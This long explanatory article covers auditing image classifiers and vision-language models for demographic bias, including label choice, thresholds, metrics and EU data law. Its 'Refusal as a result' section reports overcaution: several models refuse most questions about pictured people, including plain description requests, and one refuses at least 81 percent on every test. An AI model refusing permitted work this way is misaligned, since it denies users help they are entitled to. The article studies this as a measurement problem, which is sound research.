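Wastvedt and colleagues derive a formula for this distortion. For the miss rate, it can be written as

distortion = (M × (1 − m) × e₁ − m × (1 − M) × e₂) / s

M is the true miss rate for all doctors, m is the measured miss rate for women and s is the true share of women among the doctors. The other two terms are labelling errors. Among the doctors the classifier missed, e₁ is the measured share of women minus the true share, and e₂ is the same difference among the doctors it recognised. In the table's second row, the measured share of women among the missed doctors is 70 percent and the true share is 80, so e₁ is −0.10, while e₂ is zero. The formula gives

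(0.25 × 0.632 × −0.10) / 0.5 = −0.032

or 3.2 points below the true rate of 40 percent.

Wastvedt and colleagues developed the method for health care, where researchers often estimate a patient's race from surname and neighbourhood. An auditor without the true labels cannot know e₁ and e₂, so they suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the range of results. An image auditor could narrow the range of values by asking some of the people pictured which group they belong to, provided the sample included both people the classifier got right and people it got wrong.

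Using a classifier to supply the group labels is especially risky when auditing a gender classifier. If both classifiers rely on makeup, they will misclassify many of the same women as men, and the audit will count those women as correctly classified men.

Lafargue and colleagues account for labelling errors in a statistical test for auditing collections of pictures, for instance to check whether half the people are men. If the classifier that labels the pictures is 90 percent accurate, they replace a random 10 percent of its labels with coin flips, run the test, repeat this many times and take the median p-value. A collection that appears to be 60 percent male becomes about 59 percent male. In 135 checks against expected proportions, the corrected test found no significant difference in 20, compared with 6 for the ordinary test. In another 126 checks, which compared women with men, the correction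 changed the result in 88 and made it more lenient in 84 of those.

This protects against false alarms, but it doesn't recover the true gap. Random labelling errors already tend to shrink differences between groups, and adding more randomness shrinks them further. Lafargue and colleagues accept that their test will miss some real differences, because they fear that too many false alarms would discourage people from using it. A company that wants to show it has no problem would also benefit from a test that misses real differences.

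### The cost of finer groups

Gender Shades showed why auditors should look at intersectional groups, but each added attribute divides the pictures further. The margin of error for an error rate p measured on n pictures is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 pictures spread evenly over the groups, and the true error rate is 10 percent. The table uses FairFace's seven races and nine age bands.

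| Grouping | Groups | Pictures per group | Margin of error (points) | Total pictures needed for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 1,700 |
| Gender and race | 14 | 714 | 2.2 | 12,100 |
| Gender, race and age | 126 | 79 | 6.6 | 109,000 |

Adding nine types of disability and a category for people without one would make 1,260 groups of about eight pictures each. A single mistake would then change a group's error rate by more than 12 percentage points. Real collections are uneven, so the smallest groups would have even fewer pictures. In practice, an auditor has to choose a few intersections in advance and collect extra pictures for them.

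### What EU law allows

Recording people's race or health also raises legal problems, because EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A record of a disability will usually count as health data. It is less clear whether skin type is covered, because it is not listed but may reveal ethnic origin.

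The EU's AI Act originally included an exception that let only providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) use sensitive data to detect bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, the organisations that use them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

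The permission applies only when using the data is strictly necessary, a limit the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep, National Law Review reported. The company may use the data only if it cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

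Under these conditions, a company that wants to record the race of real people to audit an image classifier must first explain why generated faces would not be enough. The known flaws of generated faces could help it make that case. Deleting the labels makes it harder to repeat the same test on the next version of the product.

Outside auditors get less help from Article 4a, because a company cannot pass them the sensitive labels it holds under that article. They might be able to use the exception themselves as deployers, since Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A university that runs a commercial tagger on its own photographs may qualify. It is safer to ask the people in the pictures for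 explicit consent, which EU data protection law accepts as a separate basis for using sensitive data.

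## Which labels should an audit let the classifier choose from?

An audit should offer the labels that the classifier's users are likely to choose, with at least one accurate label for every kind of person in the pictures. This matters most for a zero-shot classifier such as CLIP, where the auditor writes the whole label set. When OpenAI tested CLIP in 2021, the group that fared worst depended on which harmful labels were counted, and adding the label "child" removed most of the apparent bias against young children. Researchers have since developed less arbitrary ways to choose labels, but people still have to make some of the choices in all of them.

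### OpenAI's test of harmful labels

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP choose one of 21 labels for each of 10,000 photographs from FairFace. Fourteen labels were neutral and combined "man" or "woman" with one of FairFace's seven race categories, which have themselves been criticized. Three were about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The table shows the percentage of each group's photographs that received a harmful label. The last column is the sum of the other two, since each photograph received only one label.

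| | Crime | Non-human | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

An auditor would conclude that CLIP treats White people worst, with Indian people close behind, after testing only crime labels, but that it treats Black people worst by a wide margin after testing only non-human labels. If the auditor counts both kinds, the three highest totals are too close to rank with about 1,400 photographs per group. The total also gives "thief" and "gorilla" equal weight, though few people would consider them equally bad labels for a picture of a Black person.

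### How labels compete

The scores that CLIP converts into shares are 100 times the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the picture and each label. The conversion uses a formula called the softmax:

share of label i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of all the labels in the set. The invented example below shows the shares for one picture of a boy before and after the auditor adds "child" to the set.

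| | Score | Share with two labels | Share with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thief" | 21 | 62% | 11% |
| "Man" | 20.5 | 38% | 7% |
| "Child" | 23 | – | 82% |

The model still gives "thief" a score of 21 for this picture, and the share for "thief" is still about 1.6 times that of "man". But "child" scores higher than either, and small differences in score become large differences in share.

Adding a label can therefore reduce the number of pictures assigned to each of the other labels, but never increase it. An auditor can lower the rate of harmful labels by adding harmless ones, or raise it by adding more harmful ones, without changing the model.

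Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" because people under 20 had received harmful labels most often. The table shows the percentage of each age group that received a crime or non-human label.

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
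| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Children aged 3 to 9 had the highest rate in the table with the original labels but the lowest with one more label. The neutral labels in the original set all described men or women, so none suited a small child, and a harmful label had to score only slightly higher to be chosen.

The rate depends on the labels a user writes, so neither column is the true rate. If a shop set up CLIP to sort people on camera into "customer" and "thief", its label set would also have no label for children, so the results without "child" would better indicate the risk. The second column would be closer for a photo app whose labels include "child" and "baby".

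### Do the neutral labels fit everyone equally well?

The same competition may explain why CLIP gave crime labels to White people more often than to Black people. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, note that CLIP links White people with the label "white" less strongly than it links other groups with their labels. This may be because people seldom mention that someone is white when they caption a picture. A harmful label would then outscore the neutral one more easily in pictures of White people, and the high rate of crime labels would partly reflect a poor fit with "white". OpenAI's researchers did not test this, but one could do so by replacing the fourteen neutral labels with one that applies to everybody.

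*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) kept the seven harmful labels but offered only one neutral label, "human being", and used different photographs, the 597 Chicago Face Database portraits from earlier studies of tagging services. OpenAI's CLIP chose "human being" for 13.4 percent of the portraits and a harmful label, most often "suspicious person", for nearly 87 percent. The rate of harmful labels had been about 20 percent on FairFace, with fourteen neutral labels.

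Some of the increase may come from the portraits, which look rather like police photographs. CLIP is also unlikely to choose "human being", because hardly anyone captions a portrait that way. The 87 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how CLIP would behave with ordinary labels such as "man" and "woman".

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, because each model chose from the same labels. The table compares three models of the same design, one from OpenAI and two trained on the public LAION collections of web pictures. All figures are percentages.

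| Training data | Labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 13.4 | 20.4 | 22.1 |
| LAION, 400 million pictures | 18.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| LAION, 2 billion pictures | 9.4 | 77.4 | 41.3 |

The model trained on more LAION pictures was slightly more accurate on ImageNet but labelled Black men "criminal" more than five times as often. More data does not always have this effect. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises a later study of 14 models. In some large models, the larger collection raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men, but in some smaller models it lowered that probability.

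An audit can also split the harmful labels into separate tests. *DataComp* (2023), a project on training data for models like CLIP, repeated OpenAI's experiment with the crime labels in one set and the non-human labels in another. Its models assigned a non-human label to at most 0.1 percent of any group. But these models were trained on images with blurred faces, so the low rate may have little to do with separating the labels.

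### A thousand labels for objects and animals

Some auditors borrow a standard list of labels instead of writing their own, but such a list may describe people poorly. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet's 1,000 labels, mostly for objects and animals, and added "people" and "face". They marked 20 labels as harmful: 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach". They ran several versions of CLIP and a newer model, BLIP-2, on cropped faces from Casual Conversations. They counted a face as harmfully labelled if at least three of the model's top five labels were among those 20.

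On average, this happened to 72.9 percent of people with the darkest skin type and 21.6 percent of those with lighter skin. For BLIP-2 alone, the figures were 44.5 and 6.7 percent. The gender gap changed direction between models. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5 percent of women and 27.5 percent of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6 percent of women and 45.7 percent of men.

The label set inflates these rates because few of its labels suit a cropped face. A model could rank "people" first and "face" second and still have three places to fill. If it filled them with three kinds of monkey, the audit would count the picture as harmfully labelled, even though a user who saw only the top label would read "people".

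This does not explain the gap between skin tones, since the list and the counting rule were the same for everyone. Face masks greatly reduced the rate in every model, which suggests that the models respond to features such as the mouth and nose.

### The threshold

The auditor must also decide how far down the list of labels to look. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the study of Congress portraits with CLIP, first using a set of 300 occupations as labels. They counted every label with a share above 4 percent, then lowered the threshold to 0.5 percent. At 4 percent, the leading labels for both women and men included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

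The lower threshold, 0.5 percent, picks up very faint associations. If CLIP scored all 300 labels equally, each would get 0.33 percent, so a label needs only one and a half times an equal share to pass. The meaning of a threshold therefore depends on the number of labels. With eight labels, an equal share is 12.5 percent, and a label could pass the 4 percent threshold while fitting worse than most of the others.

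The researchers also tried a label set made of all the tags Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the portraits. At a threshold of 4 percent, CLIP used labels about hair more often for women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often for men. At 0.5 percent, the labels that most distinguished men included "suit" and "tie", probably because CLIP now gave "executive" and similar labels to women too. An auditor who used only the higher threshold would report that CLIP describes women by their looks and men by their work, and would miss that the labels distinguishing men at the lower threshold were also about appearance.

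### Pairs of labels

An auditor can simplify the classifier's choice by offering only two labels at a time. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) used pairs such as "criminal" and "innocent person", "CEO" and "secretary", and "drug dealer" and "pedestrian". The result depends heavily on which harmless label is paired with the harmful one. For example, the classifier may choose "drug dealer" for a photograph taken indoors because the photograph doesn't look much like one of a pedestrian.

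For one collection of pictures, the researchers left out the pairs on which CLIP showed no disparity, to avoid misrepresenting the average. But leaving them out makes the average larger. If two of ten pairs show a gap of 10 points and the rest show none, the average gap is 2 points across all ten pairs and 10 points across those two.

### A list of 374 words

Hamidieh and colleagues tried to cover more kinds of bias with So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in ten categories: appearance, behaviour, education and employment, crime, health, geography and media, politics, religion, occupation, and stereotypes. They took words from earlier studies and asked the language model GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40 percent of its suggestions. They acknowledge that the list has a Western slant.

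They also ran the comparison in reverse, ranking pictures for each word. For each one, they wrote a caption such as "a photo of an ambitious person" and retrieved the 100 FairFace pictures closest to it. Because each word has its own ranking, adding a word to the list does not affect the results for the others.

The researchers used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the 100 pictures were spread over the groups. It is 1 if every group has an equal share and 0 if one group has all the pictures. For gender, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.47. They averaged the scores within each category for four versions of CLIP. Gender bias was clearly strongest for occupations, and racial bias for religion, politics and education.

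The longer list revealed associations that OpenAI's labels could not. OpenAI's CLIP strongly linked "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men, although Middle Eastern people came only third on the 2021 crime labels. When OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, retrieved pictures for "homemaker", more than half showed Indian women.

One of the four models, which had undergone extra training to reduce gender bias, had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that removing one kind of bias can make another worse. That is plausible, but the model came from a different version of CLIP than the one they compared it with, so some of the racial bias may have been there before the extra training.

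Retrieval always returns 100 pictures from a collection of tens of thousands, even if the word fits none of them. The test therefore shows whose faces the model ranks closest to "terrorist", but not how often it would choose that label. It also treats an uneven split as bias for every word, including "tall" and "old".

### Searching thousands of labels

Large tagging systems have far more labels than So-B-IT. Open Images has about 20,000 labels and 10 million pictures. To compare true positive rates for every label, an auditor would need a complete record of whether each label applies to each picture, which would take about 200 billion yes-or-no answers.

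Bäuerle, Turker and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces*, describe a free tool that instead measures how often a label and a group occur together. Its measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI):

nPMI = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of pictures with the label, p(y) is the share that show the group, and p(x, y) is the share with both. The result is 0 if the label and the group occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do.

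Take an invented collection of 10,000 pictures, half of women and half of men.

| | Women with the label | Men with the label | nPMI for women | nPMI for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hairstyle" | 900 | 100 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| "Ballet shoe" | 9 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.17 |

Nine in ten of the people with each label are women, but the gap between the two nPMI values is more than twice as large for "hairstyle". The measure gives less weight to rare labels. This reduces false alarms based on a handful of pictures, but it would also put a rare and very offensive error, such as labeling a person "gorilla", far down the list.

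People doing this work at Google had been reading through spreadsheets of such values. The tool sorts the labels by the gap between two groups, shows how many pictures each value is based on, and lets the user flag a label as a problem or hide it. It also places labels with similar meanings close together. In Open Images, this revealed a cluster of boxing labels that were all associated more with men.

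Bäuerle and colleagues leave it to people to flag problems, arguing that no algorithm can decide whether a gap is a problem because the answer depends on the developer's goal. In their example, a model gives the label "high income" to men more often than to women. A developer who wants only to reproduce the data might accept this, while one concerned about the effect on society would probably not.

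### Finding groups and words that nobody listed

Other methods search for groups that the auditor did not think of. FairVis, a 2019 tool that Bäuerle and colleagues describe, suggests subgroups to examine, but it needs a record of each person's attributes. Slice discovery methods can work without these records. They cluster the pictures a classifier got wrong by the similarity of their embeddings, then use a vision-language model to find a phrase that describes each cluster. An auditor of the label "doctor" might learn that many of the errors fit the phrase "a woman in a headscarf".

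The phrase a model uses to name a cluster is only a lead, because the model has biases too and may describe the people in the pictures when the common factor is the lighting. The auditor still has to look at the pictures and test the classifier on new ones from the suspected group.

*BiasDora* (2024) lets a model describe pictures freely and finds the words it uses unusually often for one group. To decide which of these associations may be harmful, it measures how negative, toxic or disrespectful the words are. It prioritizes negative associations, though it acknowledges that positive ones can also reinforce stereotypes. Such a ranking would probably miss the main result from the Congress portraits, because "smile" and "hairstyle" are not negative words.

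### Comparing models with one another

In *VISTA* (July 2026), Liao, Deng and Ren look for answers that set one model apart from others. They tested six models, GPT-4o-mini and five small ones that anyone can download, on 19 topics, including five racial groups, four companies and political issues such as gun control. For each topic they generated 10 pictures and wrote 10 questions, such as "What impression does this person give you?" Each model answered each question about each picture 10 times, and a language model then grouped the answers that meant the same thing.

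A model's suspicion score on a question is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how consistent its ten answers are, and the other measures how much they differ from those of the other five models. If a model gives the same answer every time and no other model gives it, the score is 1. If half of the other models' answers match that answer, the score is 0.56, just below the 0.6 at which Liao and colleagues flag a case.

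Of 11,400 cases, 142 were flagged, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of these. LLaVA-NeXT accounted for 84, including one in which it linked a Black person's facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities.

The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot detect a bias that most of the models share. This is a serious gap, because models trained on similar web images are likely to pick up the same stereotypes. If all six models had described women by their looks, the method would have flagged none of them.

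### Refusal as a result

Two of the models in the comparison often refused to answer questions about people. The table shows the percentage of questions that each refused, counting empty answers and general statements about not judging by appearance as refusals.

| | Asian | Hispanic | White | Black | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
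| Qwen2-VL | 50.8 | 41.4 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Other four models | 0.4–1.8 | 0.6–2.0 | 0.5–2.2 | 0.2–1.5 | 0.3–1.2 |

Differences between models account for most of the range in refusal rates, 0 to 65 percent, that Liao and colleagues describe across groups. Within a single model, the largest gap between groups was about 16 points, and even that is uncertain because each group had only ten pictures. Both models saw the same pictures, so something unusual about those of Asian people could have made both refuse more often. The gap persisted with real photographs from FairFace, but that test also used only ten per group.

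Refusing to answer is reasonable for four of the ten questions, which called for a judgement of the person, such as what kind of personality they might have. A refusal is harder to defend for the other six, which asked for things like a description.

Leaving refusals out of the results can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a model sees 100 pictures from each of two groups and gives an insulting answer to 10 in each. If it refuses to answer for 60 pictures in the first group and 20 in the second, insults make up 25 percent of its answers for the first group and 12.5 percent for the second. An audit should therefore report refusals as a separate outcome and calculate the other rates over all the pictures.

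Some models refuse to answer so often that older tests no longer work. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran four existing tests on five models. The models refused between 35 and 100 percent of the questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at least 81 percent on every test.

Their alternative pairs a FairFace photograph with a request that is not about the person in it. The user adds a note such as "I've attached my photo" and asks the model to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a term or answer an exam question. None of the five models refused. The researchers compared the answers given to different groups of users on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100 (the largest possible difference). The table shows the results for 4 of the 20 models they tested this way.

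| | Story: gender | Story: race | Explanation: gender | Explanation: race | Exam: gender | Exam: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The stories tended to give male users characters with jobs such as mechanic and female users characters with jobs such as nurse. Hirota and colleagues allow a model to match the character's gender to the user's. A model that did so and gave its female characters stereotypical jobs would score badly, even if the user's gender didn't directly affect the choice of job. The scores also can't fall below zero, so random variation alone produces a positive score and may account for the smallest values in the table.

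Models' scores on one task correlated only weakly with their scores on the others (between −0.11 and 0.21), so the choice of task matters here much as the choice of labels does for CLIP. Unlike the earlier tests, this method measures whether a model treats users differently because of their appearance. A model could do well on it and still tag pictures of women and men unequally.

### Does discovery remove the choice?

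Automatic discovery mostly moves the choice of labels to a later step. So-B-IT depends on which words its makers kept, and the Google tool depends on which labels a person flags. *BiasDora* depends on its measures of harm, and *VISTA* depends on the topics and the other models. Discovery is still useful, because an auditor writing the labels by hand would probably not have thought to compare "homemaker" across races.

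Choosing labels after seeing the results can distort an audit's findings. With thousands of labels, some will show a large gap by chance, and an auditor can pick the most alarming ones or, if the audit is for the developer, the most reassuring. One safeguard is to choose labels using half of the pictures, fix the list, and report only the results from the other half.

Publishing results for several label sets, including one that real users wrote, would also help when auditing a zero-shot classifier. A commercial tagger with a fixed list of labels leaves less room for manipulation, because the auditor cannot add or remove competing labels, only choose which of the tagger's labels to count.

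## How much do the metric and the sample change the result?

The choice of metric and sample can decide whether a classifier passes an audit. A gap between groups can grow, vanish or reverse when the auditor changes the metric, threshold or mix of pictures, even if the model stays the same. Auditors can therefore reach a misleading result by mistake, or choose a metric and sample that give the result they want.

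### The mix of pictures

Precision depends on prevalence, as the example of the label "doctor" showed at the start. Hall and colleagues give the formula, with α for prevalence:

precision = α × TPR / (α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR)

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 for both men and women. If the label applies to half of the pictures of men, precision for men is

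(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.94

If it applies to a tenth of the pictures of women, precision for women is

(0.1 × 0.80) / (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

An audit that compared precision would report a gap of 30 percentage points, although the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups. The gap comes from how common the label is in each set of pictures. It still matters to anyone who uses a collection with that mix, because more than a third of the women given the label are labelled incorrectly.

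Many audits use average precision, which has the same weakness. The auditor ranks the pictures by the classifier's score for a label, calculates the precision at each picture where the label truly applies, and averages the results. If the label applies only to the first and third pictures in a ranking, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. Adding a copy of the second picture would change the precisions to 1/1 and 2/4 and lower the average to 0.75. The area under the curve (AUC), which the chest X-ray studies used, does not depend on prevalence in this way.

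### The threshold

Auditors like average precision because, unlike true and false positive rates, it needs no threshold. The gap between groups in those rates can be very different at another threshold. The table shows invented results, in percentages, for one classifier at two thresholds. Accuracy is calculated for a collection in which the label applies to half of each group's pictures.

| | Men | Women | Gap in points |
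|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, threshold 0.5 | 95 | 94 | 1 |
| False positive rate, threshold 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 87.5 | 92 | 4.5 |
| True positive rate, threshold 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| False positive rate, threshold 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.9 | 79 | 69.5 | 9.5 |

If an auditor fails any classifier with a gap of more than 5 points, then at the lower threshold this one passes on true positives and fails on false positives. At the higher threshold it does the opposite. Accuracy is higher for women at one threshold and for men at the other.

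The most useful threshold to test is therefore the one customers will use, or several if they can change it. The same problem affects comparisons between products. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, Singal (2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms in NIST's age estimation tests changes with the threshold, the weight given to each age, the demographic group and the image resolution.

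An auditor can also shrink a gap by giving each group its own threshold. Some studies of face matching did this, choosing the threshold that gave each group its highest accuracy. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) strongly discourages the practice because it makes systems look fairer than they are. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends one threshold for everybody, with separate error rates for each group. That is also closer to how most products work, since they seldom know which group a person belongs to.

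### CLIP on 364 concepts

Hall and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by auditing one version of CLIP several times. They used Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 pictures in which annotators had drawn boxes around objects and named them. They kept the 364 concepts that appeared in at least 50 pictures of each gender group, then repeated the audits with 72 concepts from MSCOCO.

Neither collection records anyone's gender. Like earlier researchers, Hall and colleagues inferred it from the annotators' words, such as "man", "bride" or "grandfather", and dropped pictures described with both male and female words. This method is rough because annotators may mention gender mainly when it surprises them, writing "female doctor" for a woman but just "doctor" for a man.

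Some of the words did not refer to people. Annotators of Visual Genome often tagged a large and a small animal as "mother" and "child", so a picture of a bear and its cub could count as a picture of a woman. The gap for the concept "bear" shrank when the researchers ignored these words. They also tried ignoring boxes that filled only a small part of the picture, because an annotator can hardly judge the gender of a tiny figure.

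These changes affected true and false positive rates more than average precision. The gap in false positives for "wristlet" was statistically significant under some rules for selecting pictures but not others. The thresholds may explain this. The researchers chose one for each concept using a fifth of the pictures, so a different selection could produce a different threshold.

Average precision was more sensitive to prevalence. To control for prevalence, Hall and colleagues sampled one picture with the concept for every five without it, in both groups and for every concept. They repeated the sampling 250 times to estimate the margin of error. The gap shrank or disappeared for several concepts on which CLIP had seemed to do better for women, including "umbrella", "dress" and "hair". For "earring" and "helmet", the gap changed direction.

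Invented numbers for "earring" show how that can happen. Suppose CLIP recognises earrings in 70 percent of the women's pictures that contain them and 80 percent of the men's, with a false positive rate of 5 percent for both. If earrings appear in 30 percent of the women's pictures and 5 percent of the men's, precision is 86 percent for women and 46 percent for men. With the fixed ratio of one picture with earrings to five without, precision is 74 percent for women and 76 percent for men.

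Average precision over all 364 concepts did not differ significantly between the groups with the usual method, but with the fixed ratio CLIP did significantly better on pictures of men. The same happened on MSCOCO. The gap probably did not appear with the usual method because pictures of women contained more examples of concepts such as dresses, which raised the scores for women.

Even with a fixed ratio, the pictures of men and women can differ in other ways. For example, ties may appear with suits more often in pictures of men, which would make the ties easier to recognise. Women also appear more often in paintings, signs and black-and-white photographs in these collections, which may make their pictures harder to classify. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from the collections.

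### Matching one list of labels to another

CLIP can use any words as labels, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels may have none that matches the label in the test collection. The auditor then has to decide which of the classifier's labels count as correct. In a second study, Hall and colleagues tested two object recognition models on Dollar Street with two sets of label matches from earlier research. The table gives some examples.

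| Dollar Street label | Accepted answers, first set | Accepted answer, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Roofs | Roof | Tile roof |
| Parking lots | Garage | Parking meter |
| Phones | Phone, telephone or telephone set | Cellphone |
| Lock on front door | Lock | Padlock |
| Bikes | Bike, bicycle, cycle or wheel | All-terrain bike |

For one model, the gap for Africa was larger with the second set. A model that correctly answers "roof" for a thatched house gets no credit if only "tile roof" is accepted. With either set, a model that recognises a car park could be marked wrong, because a car park is neither a garage nor a parking meter.

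Fixing the ratio of pictures at one to four reduced many of the gaps between continents. It also changed how the two models compared, and for "bookcase" it reversed which had the larger gap. Before the researchers removed rare concepts, many of the largest gaps came from a handful of pictures. For example, Africa had one picture of a musical instrument and Europe had seven. Hall and colleagues recommend dropping concepts with too few pictures in each group, and set the minimum at 30. This makes the results more reliable but leaves out objects that are common in only some places.

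### One label, different things

Hall and colleagues looked at the pictures behind the largest remaining gaps and found that the same label often meant different things in different groups. "Base" more often meant a baseball base in pictures of men and the bottom of an object in pictures of women. In MSCOCO, "tie" included decorative ties around the waist in pictures of women, but rarely in pictures of men. About 30 percent of the "showers" photographed in Asia were buckets or basins, compared with fewer than 5 percent in Europe.

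Other labels were wrong because annotators of Visual Genome had sometimes labelled hair ties as neckties, much more often in pictures of women. A classifier that detects no necktie in such a picture is right, but the audit counts this as a miss. These errors could make an unbiased classifier seem to recognise neckties only on men.

Annotators guessed some labels from the person's gender. If a picture showed a woman, they labelled a dress even when nobody could tell it from a shirt, and a handbag even when only a strap was visible. A classifier that makes the same guesses will score better against these labels than one that relies only on what is visible, so the audit rewards stereotyping.

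A large gap on one label is a reason to check the images, because faulty labels may be the cause. Hall and colleagues consider these measurements useful for finding problems and tracking progress, but not enough to certify that a model is fair.

### One number for many groups

Audits of more than two groups often combine the groups' results into a single score. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Beyond base metric* as an additional choice that people often overlook when they study intersectional groups. A made-up comparison of two classifiers, each tested on four groups, shows why this choice matters.

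| | Error rates (%) | Largest minus smallest | Average gap between two groups | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.375 |
| Classifier B | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 8 | 5.3 | 0.333 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures the gaps relative to the average error rate. The first score shows a tie, and the second makes A look fairer. The third makes B look fairer because B's average error rate is higher, even though B's error rate is higher than A's for one group and no lower for any other.

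Even for two groups, the result depends on how the auditor expresses the gap. If a classifier finds 98 percent of male doctors and 96 percent of female doctors, its detection rate for women is about 98 percent of its rate for men, but it misses women twice as often.

The score that uses the largest and smallest rates also grows by chance as the auditor adds groups. The table shows the expected gap, in percentage points, if the true error rate is 10 percent for everyone.

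| Number of groups | 100 pictures per group | 1,000 pictures per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 3.2 |

An audit of 14 groups with 100 pictures each would therefore find a gap of about 10 points in a perfectly even-handed classifier.

Researchers who test face matching have compared such scores most systematically. In 2022, when no standard existed, Howard, Laird and colleagues compared two proposed measures on 126 algorithms in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. Fime, a company that tests payment and biometric products, and academic partners evaluated 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions in *When fairness metrics disagree: operational implications for face recognition systems*, and found that the metrics can lead to different conclusions. Sanon (2026) states the result more strongly in *Certifying fairness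 in face recognition*, writing that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

Fime concludes that the right metric depends on the type of bias and offers a framework for choosing one. This is sensible, but auditors often do not know what type of bias to expect. The finding about metrics probably applies to image classifiers too, since auditors combine error rates in the same way, but the ranking of the 19 metrics may not.

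*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) also reports strong disagreement, but its evidence is much weaker. It groups people by the first letter of their names, and in the results it gives for one threshold, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order. Its index of disagreement is 0 when metrics agree completely. Calculated from those results, the index is 0.91 if accuracy and error rates are used unchanged, and 0.02 if accuracy is reversed so that a higher score always means worse performance. The index may therefore mainly reflect the fact that accuracy falls when errors rise.

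### Choosing the result

A developer can exploit this by looking for the combination that makes a model seem fair. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways of doing so. Hacking within a metric means adding or removing attributes, such as age or sex, until the metric gives the desired result. Hacking between metrics means trying one metric after another and reporting only a favourable one. Because the main definitions of fairness often conflict, the developer has a good chance of finding a favourable metric.

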